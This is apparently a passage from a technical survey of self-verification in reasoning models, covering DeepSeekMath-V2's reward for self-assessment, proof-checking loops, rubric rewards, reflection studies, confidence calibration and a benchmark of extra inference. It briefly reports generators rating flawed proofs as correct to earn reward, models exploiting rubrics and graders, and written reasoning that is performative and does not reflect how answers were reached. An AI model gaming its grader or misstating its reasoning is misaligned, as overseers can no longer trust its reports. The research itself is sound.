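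The reward also determines what score the generator should claim for its proof when it is unsure. Suppose the proof is sound with probability q and otherwise worthless. Claiming a score of 1 gives an average reward of q, while claiming 0 gives 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). The first is larger whenever q is above one half, so the reward favours whichever verdict is more likely to be right. For example, a generator that is 55% sure of its proof gets the highest average reward by calling it perfect.

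Self-assessment can also provide a training signal on problems that the generator can't solve, where RLVR gives none. Suppose the model gets a problem wrong in all eight attempts, but labels its answer wrong in two of them and right in the other six. The first two attempts each get a reward of 0.24, and the other six get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale, so the two attempts labeled wrong each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only two right answers out of eight.

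The whole reward depends on the verifier's score. If the verifier passes a bad proof and the generator also rates it perfect, the response earns the full reward.

### Replacing the human graders

As the generator improved, the errors in its proofs became subtler and experts took longer to grade them. The verifier needed examples of exactly these proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

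1. The verifier writes several separate analyses of a proof.
2. The model meta-verifies each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis stands if a majority of those checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. The team checked the procedure's labels and found that they matched expert judgement well, though the paper gives no rate of agreement.

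Repeated checking can find faults that a single check usually misses. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, 64 independent checks have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But checks by one model are not fully independent. If the model can't detect some kind of fault, every check will miss it, and the procedure will label the proof 1. The generator may well have the same weakness, because in each round the team started training the generator from the verifier's parameters.

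Human labels contain mistakes too. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed competition proofs that human graders had marked as fully correct but that models rejected. Of 20 rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors, and two were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were baseless. Automatic labels may therefore be as good as human ones when the verifier is strong, but a weak verifier would label many correct proofs as flawed in the training data.

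### Searching over proofs

The final model can improve its answers by revising them. On the hardest problems, it often can't repair every fault it finds within one response of up to 128,000 tokens, so a program can give it back the proof and its self-assessment for another attempt.

For contest problems, the team used a larger search that combined parallel sampling with revision. The same trained model wrote and checked all the proofs:

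1. It writes 64 proofs of the problem and checks each one 64 times.
2. A program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs, and these join the pool.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 16 rounds, or stops when a proof passes all 64 checks.

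The opening pool alone takes 4,096 checks. If each revised proof also gets 64 checks, every further round adds 32,768.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems, and part of another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, for American and Canadian undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
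| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's olympiad system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, one attempt at a time | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Higher scores with up to eight successive attempts | Its own verifier |

The best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The two olympiad results were at gold-medal level, although the experts were not the contests' official graders. The Chinese olympiad and the Putnam took place in 2024, so their solutions could have been in the model's training text.

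The results graded by the model's own verifier are weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with that verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training. The Shortlist experiment has the same problem, since a revised proof might get a higher score from the verifier without being more correct. This is less of a concern for the contest proofs, which experts graded. Shao and colleagues also report that when the model failed to solve a contest problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

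Huang, Tang and colleagues tried to make checking take less compute. Their method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops and rejects the proof if it finds an error, so it needs at most seven checks. On 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions, it raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5 mini rejected from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct proofs that the model accepted fell from 92% to 85%, though some of the proofs graded correct probably had errors that the graders missed.

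### The same loop without special training

Several months before DeepSeekMath-V2, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) described a similar loop built from prompts alone. A model writes a solution, then gets a second request to improve it. The second request matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 thinking tokens per request and almost always used them all on the first attempt.

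The same model then acts as the verifier, under a different prompt. It goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification. The prompt forbids it to fix anything. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the report, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. The model then uses the report to revise its solution, and the cycle repeats. The program accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times.

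With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, had let the same models choose the best of 32 attempts per problem, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. The comparison doesn't control for computing, because Huang and Yang ran their loop as many times as they needed. They also observed how often the verifier was right only informally and didn't measure it.

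MathArena later tested the loop on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human contestants. With the loop, it scored 94.5% and would have placed third. On this kind of problem, a capable model could use criticism well enough to benefit from a loop, even though nobody had trained it specifically on proofs.

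### From contests to open problems

Some of the best-known AI results of 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step, so they did not depend on a model's judgement of its own proof. Among these results, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists OpenAI's solutions to ten open problems in August and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. There is no such program for proofs in ordinary language, so a check-and-revise loop has to rely on another model.

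Rethlas, an open-source system that Liu helped build, is one such loop. Its generator keeps a record of its examples, failed attempts and partial results from round to round. Its verifier starts afresh each time and receives only the proof and its references, so the reasoning that produced a mistake can't affect its verdict. The loop ends when the verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps.

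Nie and colleagues combined Rethlas with OSVerify, a stricter verifier of their own, to work on relative Langlands duality, a set of conjectures that connect two kinds of quantity in number theory, periods of automorphic forms and special values of L-functions. The system proved three open statements without a formal proof checker. Mathematicians had previously proved one of them, the automorphic commutator relation, only under extra assumptions. OSVerify accepted or rejected candidate proofs during the search, and human experts confirmed the final ones.

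OSVerify separates finding faults from judging them. A proposer splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A validator then judges each possible error several times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms a serious one. The researchers wanted a verifier that would reject as many bad proofs as possible while losing few good ones, because good ones are rare and experts have little time. If p is the share of candidate proofs that are valid, the number of accepted proofs an expert must read for each valid one is

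1 + (1 − p)(1 − b)/(p(1 − g))

Here b is the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, and g is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Nie and colleagues tested three methods on research-level problems with gpt-oss-120b, capping g at 5%. The last column gives the formula's result for a hypothetical case in which one candidate in 20 is valid and g is exactly 5%.

| Method | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one |
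|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 checks | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a validator trained by reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Even with the best of these methods, the expert would read seven or eight invalid proofs for every valid one. The researchers also chose each method's rejection threshold using the test proofs, so results on new proofs could be worse. They deliberately used a weak model to imitate problems that a verifier can't reliably check, and used stronger models for the Langlands work.

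Some proofs that pass such loops still contain mistakes. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, took 44 minutes to prove a result about algebraic groups on which GPT-5.5 Pro alone had failed. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, but Rethlas must quote every cited result in full. According to Liu, the system cited a survey instead, but its version of the theorem lacked the part the proof needed.

In another case, Ju, Gao and colleagues used Rethlas to settle a 2014 question in commutative algebra (*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, 2026). Rethlas's own verifier accepted the proof, but a second system, Archon, then translated it into Lean and had to fill substantial gaps in the proof and in the works it cited.

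Reviews by different models can miss the same error. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proved a conjecture about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of AI review found nothing wrong with an early draft, but OSVerify then found a mistake. It also found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and OpenAI's own models had missed every one of those mistakes. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. Most of these comparisons come from people who built the systems, though the experts' confirmations give them some outside support.

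Other research groups add checks that don't depend on the model. In *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), one model writes proofs about very small abstract computers and grades them on DeepSeek's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. A program first tests each conjecture against all the recorded data, and only those that predict every case correctly go on to the proof stage. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system with several provers and one verifier, and treats its output as "candidate mathematics" until a human or a formal system has checked it.

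### Rubrics outside mathematics

DeepSeek's three-point scale is a simple rubric, a written statement of what a grader should look for. Developers can also write rubrics for medical advice, essays or research plans, and have a model grade responses against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a generalisation of RLVR. Each question has its own list of criteria, and each criterion j has a weight w_j and a result c_j, which says whether the response meets it. With weights that add up to 1, the reward is

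w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k

RLVR is the case with a single criterion, a match with the answer key, of weight 1.

Suppose a user asks a model about sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 0.6 for telling the user to call an ambulance, 0.3 for describing the warning signs correctly and 0.1 for plain language. A response that correctly describes the signs in plain language but doesn't mention an ambulance earns 0.4. Responses in a group will often earn different rewards, so GRPO can use them to train the model even if none meets every criterion.

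Rubrics are also useful when there is an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious steps which a right-or-wrong reward would accept, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. It also covers research in which combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either kind of reward alone. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers have used expert rubrics to evaluate reasoning in high-stakes professions and attempts to replicate research.

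Grading by rubric extends to these subjects more easily than DeepSeek's automatic labelling does. One confirmed fatal error invalidates a proof, and a proof with no errors is correct, so more checking makes the label more accurate. An essay can meet every criterion in a rubric and still mislead readers because the rubric's author left something out. Finding no fault after many checks is therefore much weaker evidence that an essay is good than that a proof is correct. In experimental science, a model can criticise the reasoning behind a prediction, but someone still has to run the experiment to find out whether the prediction holds.

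A model in training can also exploit a rubric, just as DeepSeek's model exploited a learned score for helpfulness. Specific criteria should be harder to exploit than one overall judgment, but if the grader is also a model, the model in training may still learn to write answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

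## Do a model's self-checks find its mistakes?

Training on final answers rewards every check in a successful chain of thought, including checks that changed nothing. To learn how many checks matter, researchers have to look at what happens to the answer after each check in a finished chain.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the AMC (an easier school contest), Olympiad Bench and MATH500. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each chain of thought and marked every line that gave a candidate answer. Human annotators reviewed 426 of these marks and judged 94% of them correct. The study counted the text between one candidate answer and the next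 as one reflection, and a program compared both answers with the answer key.

Over 90% of reflections left the model's answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per solution on MATH500, but 4.3 on the much harder AIME 2024.

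The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. A chain that corrects a wrong answer and then confirms the new one four times contains five reflections, only one of which is corrective. Most first answers are already right, which leaves little to correct. Reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.2% to 84.7%, removing almost a fifth of its errors.

Results also differ widely between tests, which the averages don't show. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first candidate answer to the final one.

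| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Olympiad Bench | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | +0.4 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +8.6 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.4 | +2.9 | +1.2 | +7.6 | +5.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.1 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +5.8 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +4.2 | +3.2 |

On Olympiad Bench, reflection removed more than a quarter of Magistral Small's errors, but some of these gains may come from how they were measured. About 6% of gpt-oss-120b's marks were wrong, and if it marked an intermediate value as an answer, the next candidate answer would look like a correction.

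### What examples of reflection teach

Models trained on long chains full of confirmations still do better than models trained on shorter ones. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each chain after its first, second, and each later candidate answer through the sixth, and had the original model write the final reply from each cut. The six resulting training sets had 28 million tokens each, but the set with one candidate answer per chain covered 6,754 questions, while the set with six covered 3,405.

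They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. With Qwen3-8B's chains, models trained on the six-answer set were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the one-answer set, despite seeing half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for the other 0.3, although the models used 5,636 more tokens per solution on reflection. With R1's chains, reflection accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain.

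Kang and colleagues varied the share of training examples that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%, and accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points, with no trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, regardless of that share. This agrees with the SCoRe experiments, in which imitating corrections did not teach a model to correct itself.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. It raised the first-answer accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that chains rich in reflection show a model several routes to the same answer, which helps it choose a good one the first time. They didn't test this explanation directly.

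### Cutting reflection short

If most reflection changes nothing, a program can save tokens by ending it early. Kang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to control when Qwen3-8B stops reasoning. One detects candidate answers as the model writes them. The other uses only the question to predict whether reflection will fix a mistake. Their program stops the model at the first candidate answer, or at the third if the second classifier predicts that reflection will help.

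This cut the average response by 24.5%, from 15,125 tokens to 11,414, and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. The share of wrong answers therefore rose by about a fifth, from 15.3% to 18.2%. Stopping every chain at the first candidate answer saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. With more cautious settings, the program saved 12% of tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

### Errors caught before the first answer

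Kang and colleagues count self-checks only from the first candidate answer onward, but about three-quarters of the text in Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 chains comes before that point. If the model drops a minus sign and corrects it two lines later, the correction counts as ordinary working and improves the first answer. The study's results therefore cover only the rechecking of finished answers. Some of the improvement in first answers after training could come from more checking before that answer, but this is less likely because the fine-tuned models didn't write noticeably more before reaching it.

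In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) studied the earlier part of the chain by disrupting it while models were still working. They used nine open models and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered it in one of seven ways, and had the same model continue it eight times. Three alterations were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic. Two added noise, either random characters or a Wikipedia passage. The last two, a step written by another model and a paraphrase of the chain so far, should have been harmless.

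The researchers counted a recovery when at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time. In a test that interrupted chains 30% of the way through, the recovery rate was 65.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.0% for one with 8 billion and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B took over the smallest model's disrupted chains, it recovered 97.1% of them.

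After most disruptions, phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became more common for about five sentences. The paraphrase instead halved the share of sentences that expressed doubt, from 15.3% to 7.6%. Although it kept the content, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. It also changed the style of the whole chain and often made the rest much shorter, so the missing doubt may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. In a more direct test, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each disruption in the logic problems. Early in the chain, this raised recovery from an unrelated opening by 20.5 points, but recovery from a wrong step by less than one point.

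Recovering from an invented fact made reasoning chains 11% to 22% longer in seven of the models, but nearly five times as long in Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus.

These results probably overstate how well models check their own answers in everyday use. All nine models had already solved every problem, so each could reach the right answer by starting again. Another model wrote the planted errors, which may have stood out from the surrounding text. Some may not have been errors, since the paper's example of a wrong step correctly restates the problem.

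The evidence is less encouraging when models change course without a planted error. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) analysed more than a million chains that small Qwen and Llama models wrote during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o found that the model abandoned one approach for another at some point in 6.3% of chains, and those chains were usually less accurate than the rest. This doesn't prove that changing course did harm, because a model is more likely to change course when it is stuck. The results also may not apply to a model like R1, because the models studied were weak. The one in the main experiments improved only from 31% to 35% on MATH500 during training.

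Prompting these models to think again worked better than waiting for them to do it on their own. When a model's probabilities were spread widely over possible next tokens, a sign of uncertainty, a second request beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" raised MATH500 accuracy by 8.4 points. Some of that gain may come just from having another attempt.

### Planted errors and a model's own

A model can also recover from an error without writing out a correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the chains of four open models, then scored each chain's conclusion separately from the final answer. Three of the models were smaller ones that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On GSM8K problems, 55% to 78% of their chains reached a wrong conclusion but were followed by a correct final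 answer. In one case, the chain concluded $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct. These three models wrote out a correction in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, wrote one out in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500.

The models also recovered on new problems that had never been public, so memorised answers probably don't explain all the recoveries. Phan and colleagues tested whether the models were ignoring the chain and solving the problem again in the final answer. They hid the question so that only the faulty chain was available, and silent recoveries still occurred.

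Phan and colleagues then looked for what causes these recoveries inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. They took the average activations from silent recoveries, subtracted the average activations from ordinary correct runs, and called the difference the critique vector. Adding this vector while Qwen3-4B was working raised its recovery rate on the altered GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%. Subtracting it lowered the rate to just over 50%, so the vector affects whether the model recovers.

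It helped much less on ordinary problems. With it, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 rose from 94.3% to 95.0%, and the model solved one more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score fell slightly, from 93.0% to 92.8%.

Without planted errors, the models rarely recovered from a wrong chain. The 8-billion-parameter model had the highest recovery rate, on GSM8K, where 17.5% of its chains were wrong and about 11% of those still led to the right final answer. Models recovered much more often from planted errors because these are usually in problems that the model can solve, while its own mistakes are concentrated in problems that it can't.

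The gap is therefore weak evidence of self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own answers above equally good answers from others. DeepSeek's proof generator, which labeled its flawed proofs correct, may have had this bias, or it may have learned to end every response with a claim of success. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give a model answers of equal quality from several sources. Researchers who use models as judges already treat the judged model's identity as a source of bias, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro took steps to reduce this bias when they had GPT-4o label their chains.

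### A task with rules but no single answer

A wrong sum contradicts something else in the chain of reasoning, which gives a model a chance to notice it. Many tasks offer fewer such clues. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new item had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy a published item.

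In half the sessions, the models had to invent four items. In the other half, they had to find existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Three language models graded the items, and a program told each model which of its items had failed. The model then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again.

The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but the models retried only the failed items, so the score could not go down. The same was true of the early self-correction studies that used answer keys. It is fairer to compare the success rates of first attempts and retries, which can be calculated from the published averages.

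| Task | First attempts that passed | Retries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an item | 17% | 13% |
| Find an existing question | 29% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 27% |

Reflection seems to have helped when the models could pick a different existing question, but when they invented questions, their retries did no better than first attempts. The retries came disproportionately from sessions that were going badly, which may have lowered their success rate a little.

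Of the retries that failed, 85% had the same type of fault as the original. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a 75% match, because some faults were very common. In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads spreading across a lake, on the mistaken grounds that it was not in the Cognitive Reflection Test. After the item failed, the model chose it again and gave the same justification.

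Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models. The study covers only one task and uses models from 2025 or earlier, and its graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The graders were also three of the eight models tested, although any one of them could reject an item.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

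A check that repairs nothing can still be useful if it warns the user that an answer may be wrong. For that, the model's confidence has to be calibrated: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

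ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. Some questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. More thinking helped GPT-5 up to a point: it scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high.

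Reasoning models seem to be better than other models at identifying which of their answers are likely to be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But a high correlation doesn't mean that stated confidence matches accuracy, since a model that always overstated its accuracy by 20 points could have a perfect correlation.

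Some models overstate their confidence much more than others. On question-answering tasks in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs. At the highest level of confidence, the difference between confidence and accuracy was under 1 point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

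Overconfidence was far greater on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They later dropped 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem.

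The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, so its success rate was about three times as high in the first group. It made these forecasts before starting work, which is a different skill from checking a finished proof, but the mistakes were similar. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full solution.

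### Does the written check show how the answer was reached?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a step and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They first left the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step. They then altered the earlier steps too, to see whether the step alone could lead the model back to its answer. A step's score is the average size of the two effects.

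On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less, meaning they had almost no effect. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. A check might have an effect only when something goes wrong, a possibility that the second half of the test partly addresses. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

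Another approach is to estimate from a model's activations when it settles on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this at each step for nine open models on seven tests. The internal estimate and the written text matched on whether the model had reached the right answer at only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal estimate had stopped changing but the model kept writing. The favoured answer never changed during these steps, but that is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected steps where the estimate barely changed. Their better evidence is that replacing the text of such steps left accuracy practically unchanged.

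How much of a model's written reasoning is for show depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to multiple-choice questions from the models' activations. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a second model reading the text could. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probe's predictions for R1 improved at about the same rate as those of the model reading the text, which suggests that R1 was still working out the answer as it wrote.

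Written changes of mind were also more common when the model was unsure. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation at 2.0% of steps on MMLU questions where the probe was confident throughout, and at 4.5% of steps on the rest. In a question about Python 3, the probe predicted the answer for Python 2 until R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and then the text and the prediction changed together. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model wrote "wait" and when its internal preference shifted. A written doubt therefore suggests that the question was hard for the model, but it doesn't reliably show when the model changed its answer.

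Readers can't easily tell from a model's written reasoning which steps influenced its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models that judged steps by their wording were worse at identifying the influential ones in right answers than in wrong ones. The text can also leave out a correction the model made, as in the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

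## How much is gained on different kinds of task?

Most experiments on extra inference cover one kind of task, usually mathematics, and few count the model calls used to judge or criticise answers. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues counted every call when they compared the same methods on mathematics, programming, errands in simulated apps, and command-line work. Averaged over the models, the methods' effects ranged from a gain of 6.2 percentage points to a loss of 8.6, both in programming.

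### Four kinds of task under one set of rules

Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks. The researchers chose them at random within each difficulty level, excluded any task they had given a model while developing the methods, and fixed the list before testing began.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Feedback while working | Can a program discard a bad attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 | None | Yes |
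| Contest programming | 100 | Results on a few public examples | Yes |
| App workflows | 160 | Replies from the apps | No |
| Terminal work | 30 | Output of each command | No |

Five reasoning models with low prices per token took part: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2.5. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did each task once for comparison.

Each cheap model first gave a single answer, using up to 131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming problem and up to 393,216 for the other tasks. Yang and colleagues then tried three methods, allowing the first twice as many tokens and the other two four times as many:

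- Two answers: a program keeps one of them, by vote in mathematics or by results on the public examples in programming.
- Three answers and a judge: the same model reads all three and picks one.
- Revision: the model criticises its answer, then rewrites it unless the criticism finds nothing wrong.

In app and terminal tasks, a program can't carry out the task several times and keep the best result, so the first two methods compare two or four written plans and carry out only one. For revision, the model reviews its progress after every second step.

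The table gives the average change from a single answer, in percentage points.

| Kind of task | Two answers or plans | Three answers and a judge, or four plans | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal work | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Only Flash and Qwen3-Next revised answers, because the other models' context windows were too short to hold both a full-length answer and a full-length criticism of it.

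### Mathematics: small gains, and most of them from voting

The judge helped four of the five models. Flash improved most, from 46 to 52 correct answers on the 60 problems. Qwen3-Next fell from 31 to 30. At least one of its three answers was right on 38 problems, but the judge picked a wrong one on eight of them. The average gain was 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 7.7, so the true effect could be close to zero.

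The two-answer method could hardly help, because when the two answers differed, the program treated this as a tie and chose the first.

Yang and colleagues applied a plain vote among three answers to the saved answers that the judge had seen. Of 300 single answers, 173 were right. The vote picked 182 right answers and the judge picked 185, so the vote would have gained 3.0 points, compared with the judge's 4.0. The vote would also have cost 12% to 21% less than the judge, depending on the model.

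Revision raised Flash from 46 correct answers to 48 and lowered Qwen3-Next from 31 to 30. Only one of Flash's two gains came from correcting a wrong answer. On the other problem, the first attempt had run out of tokens before reaching an answer, so revision gave the model another chance to finish.

The programming results were just as flat. Over both subjects, the two models began with 252 right answers out of 320. Revision corrected two of the 68 wrong or missing answers but made two right answers wrong, so the total did not change. The models had already reasoned at high effort before giving their first answers, so the remaining mistakes were probably ones their own checks tend to miss.

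### Programming: tests choose better than a judge

A contest problem usually comes with a few sample inputs and their correct outputs, so anyone can run a program on these before the hidden tests decide whether it is right. Keeping whichever of two programs passed more samples fixed 31 failures without causing any new ones. GLM-5 gained the most, going from 66 to 81 of the 100 problems solved.

With three programs and a judge, GLM-5's score fell to 55 and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 91 to 69. GLM-5 had written at least one correct program for 88 problems but lost 33 of them at the selection stage. In 27 of those 33 cases it never named a valid choice, so the controlling program submitted nothing. Bad judgement therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

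Yang and colleagues replayed the saved answers with an added rule that submits the first non-empty program if the judge gives no usable choice. Correct submissions across the five models rose from 376 to 437 out of 500. This turned an average loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6, without new model calls.

They also replayed the selection using only the sample inputs. This gave 453 correct submissions, close to the maximum of 457 possible with the saved programs. Leaving out the judge cut costs by 12% to 49%. The third program added little, since choosing between the first two in the same way gave 448.

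Selecting programs with the samples ensured that something got submitted, and it also led to better choices. In 98 cases, the saved programs included both right and wrong ones. The judge with the extra rule submitted a right one in 78 of these cases, while selecting with the samples did so in 94. The judge had access to the same evidence, since it could have run the samples too. Using the samples first and the judge only to break ties gave 452 correct submissions, one fewer than without the judge.

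### Tasks where mistakes stay made

In the app workflows, a model does an errand in a simulated set of apps and passes only if the final state meets every requirement. Suppose a user asks it to collect each flatmate's share of an electricity bill, and it divides the bill by four instead of five. In a mathematics problem, that error would make one candidate answer wrong, and a vote among the candidates could still discard it. Here, the model has already sent four payment requests for the wrong amount. To recover, it has to notice the error, cancel every request and send new ones, and it fails the task if it gets any of those steps wrong.

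The feedback is also less useful than the result of a programming test. An app may confirm that it sent a payment request, but the model can't tell from this that the amount is wrong. With a written plan, the model has even less to check, because nothing has happened yet.

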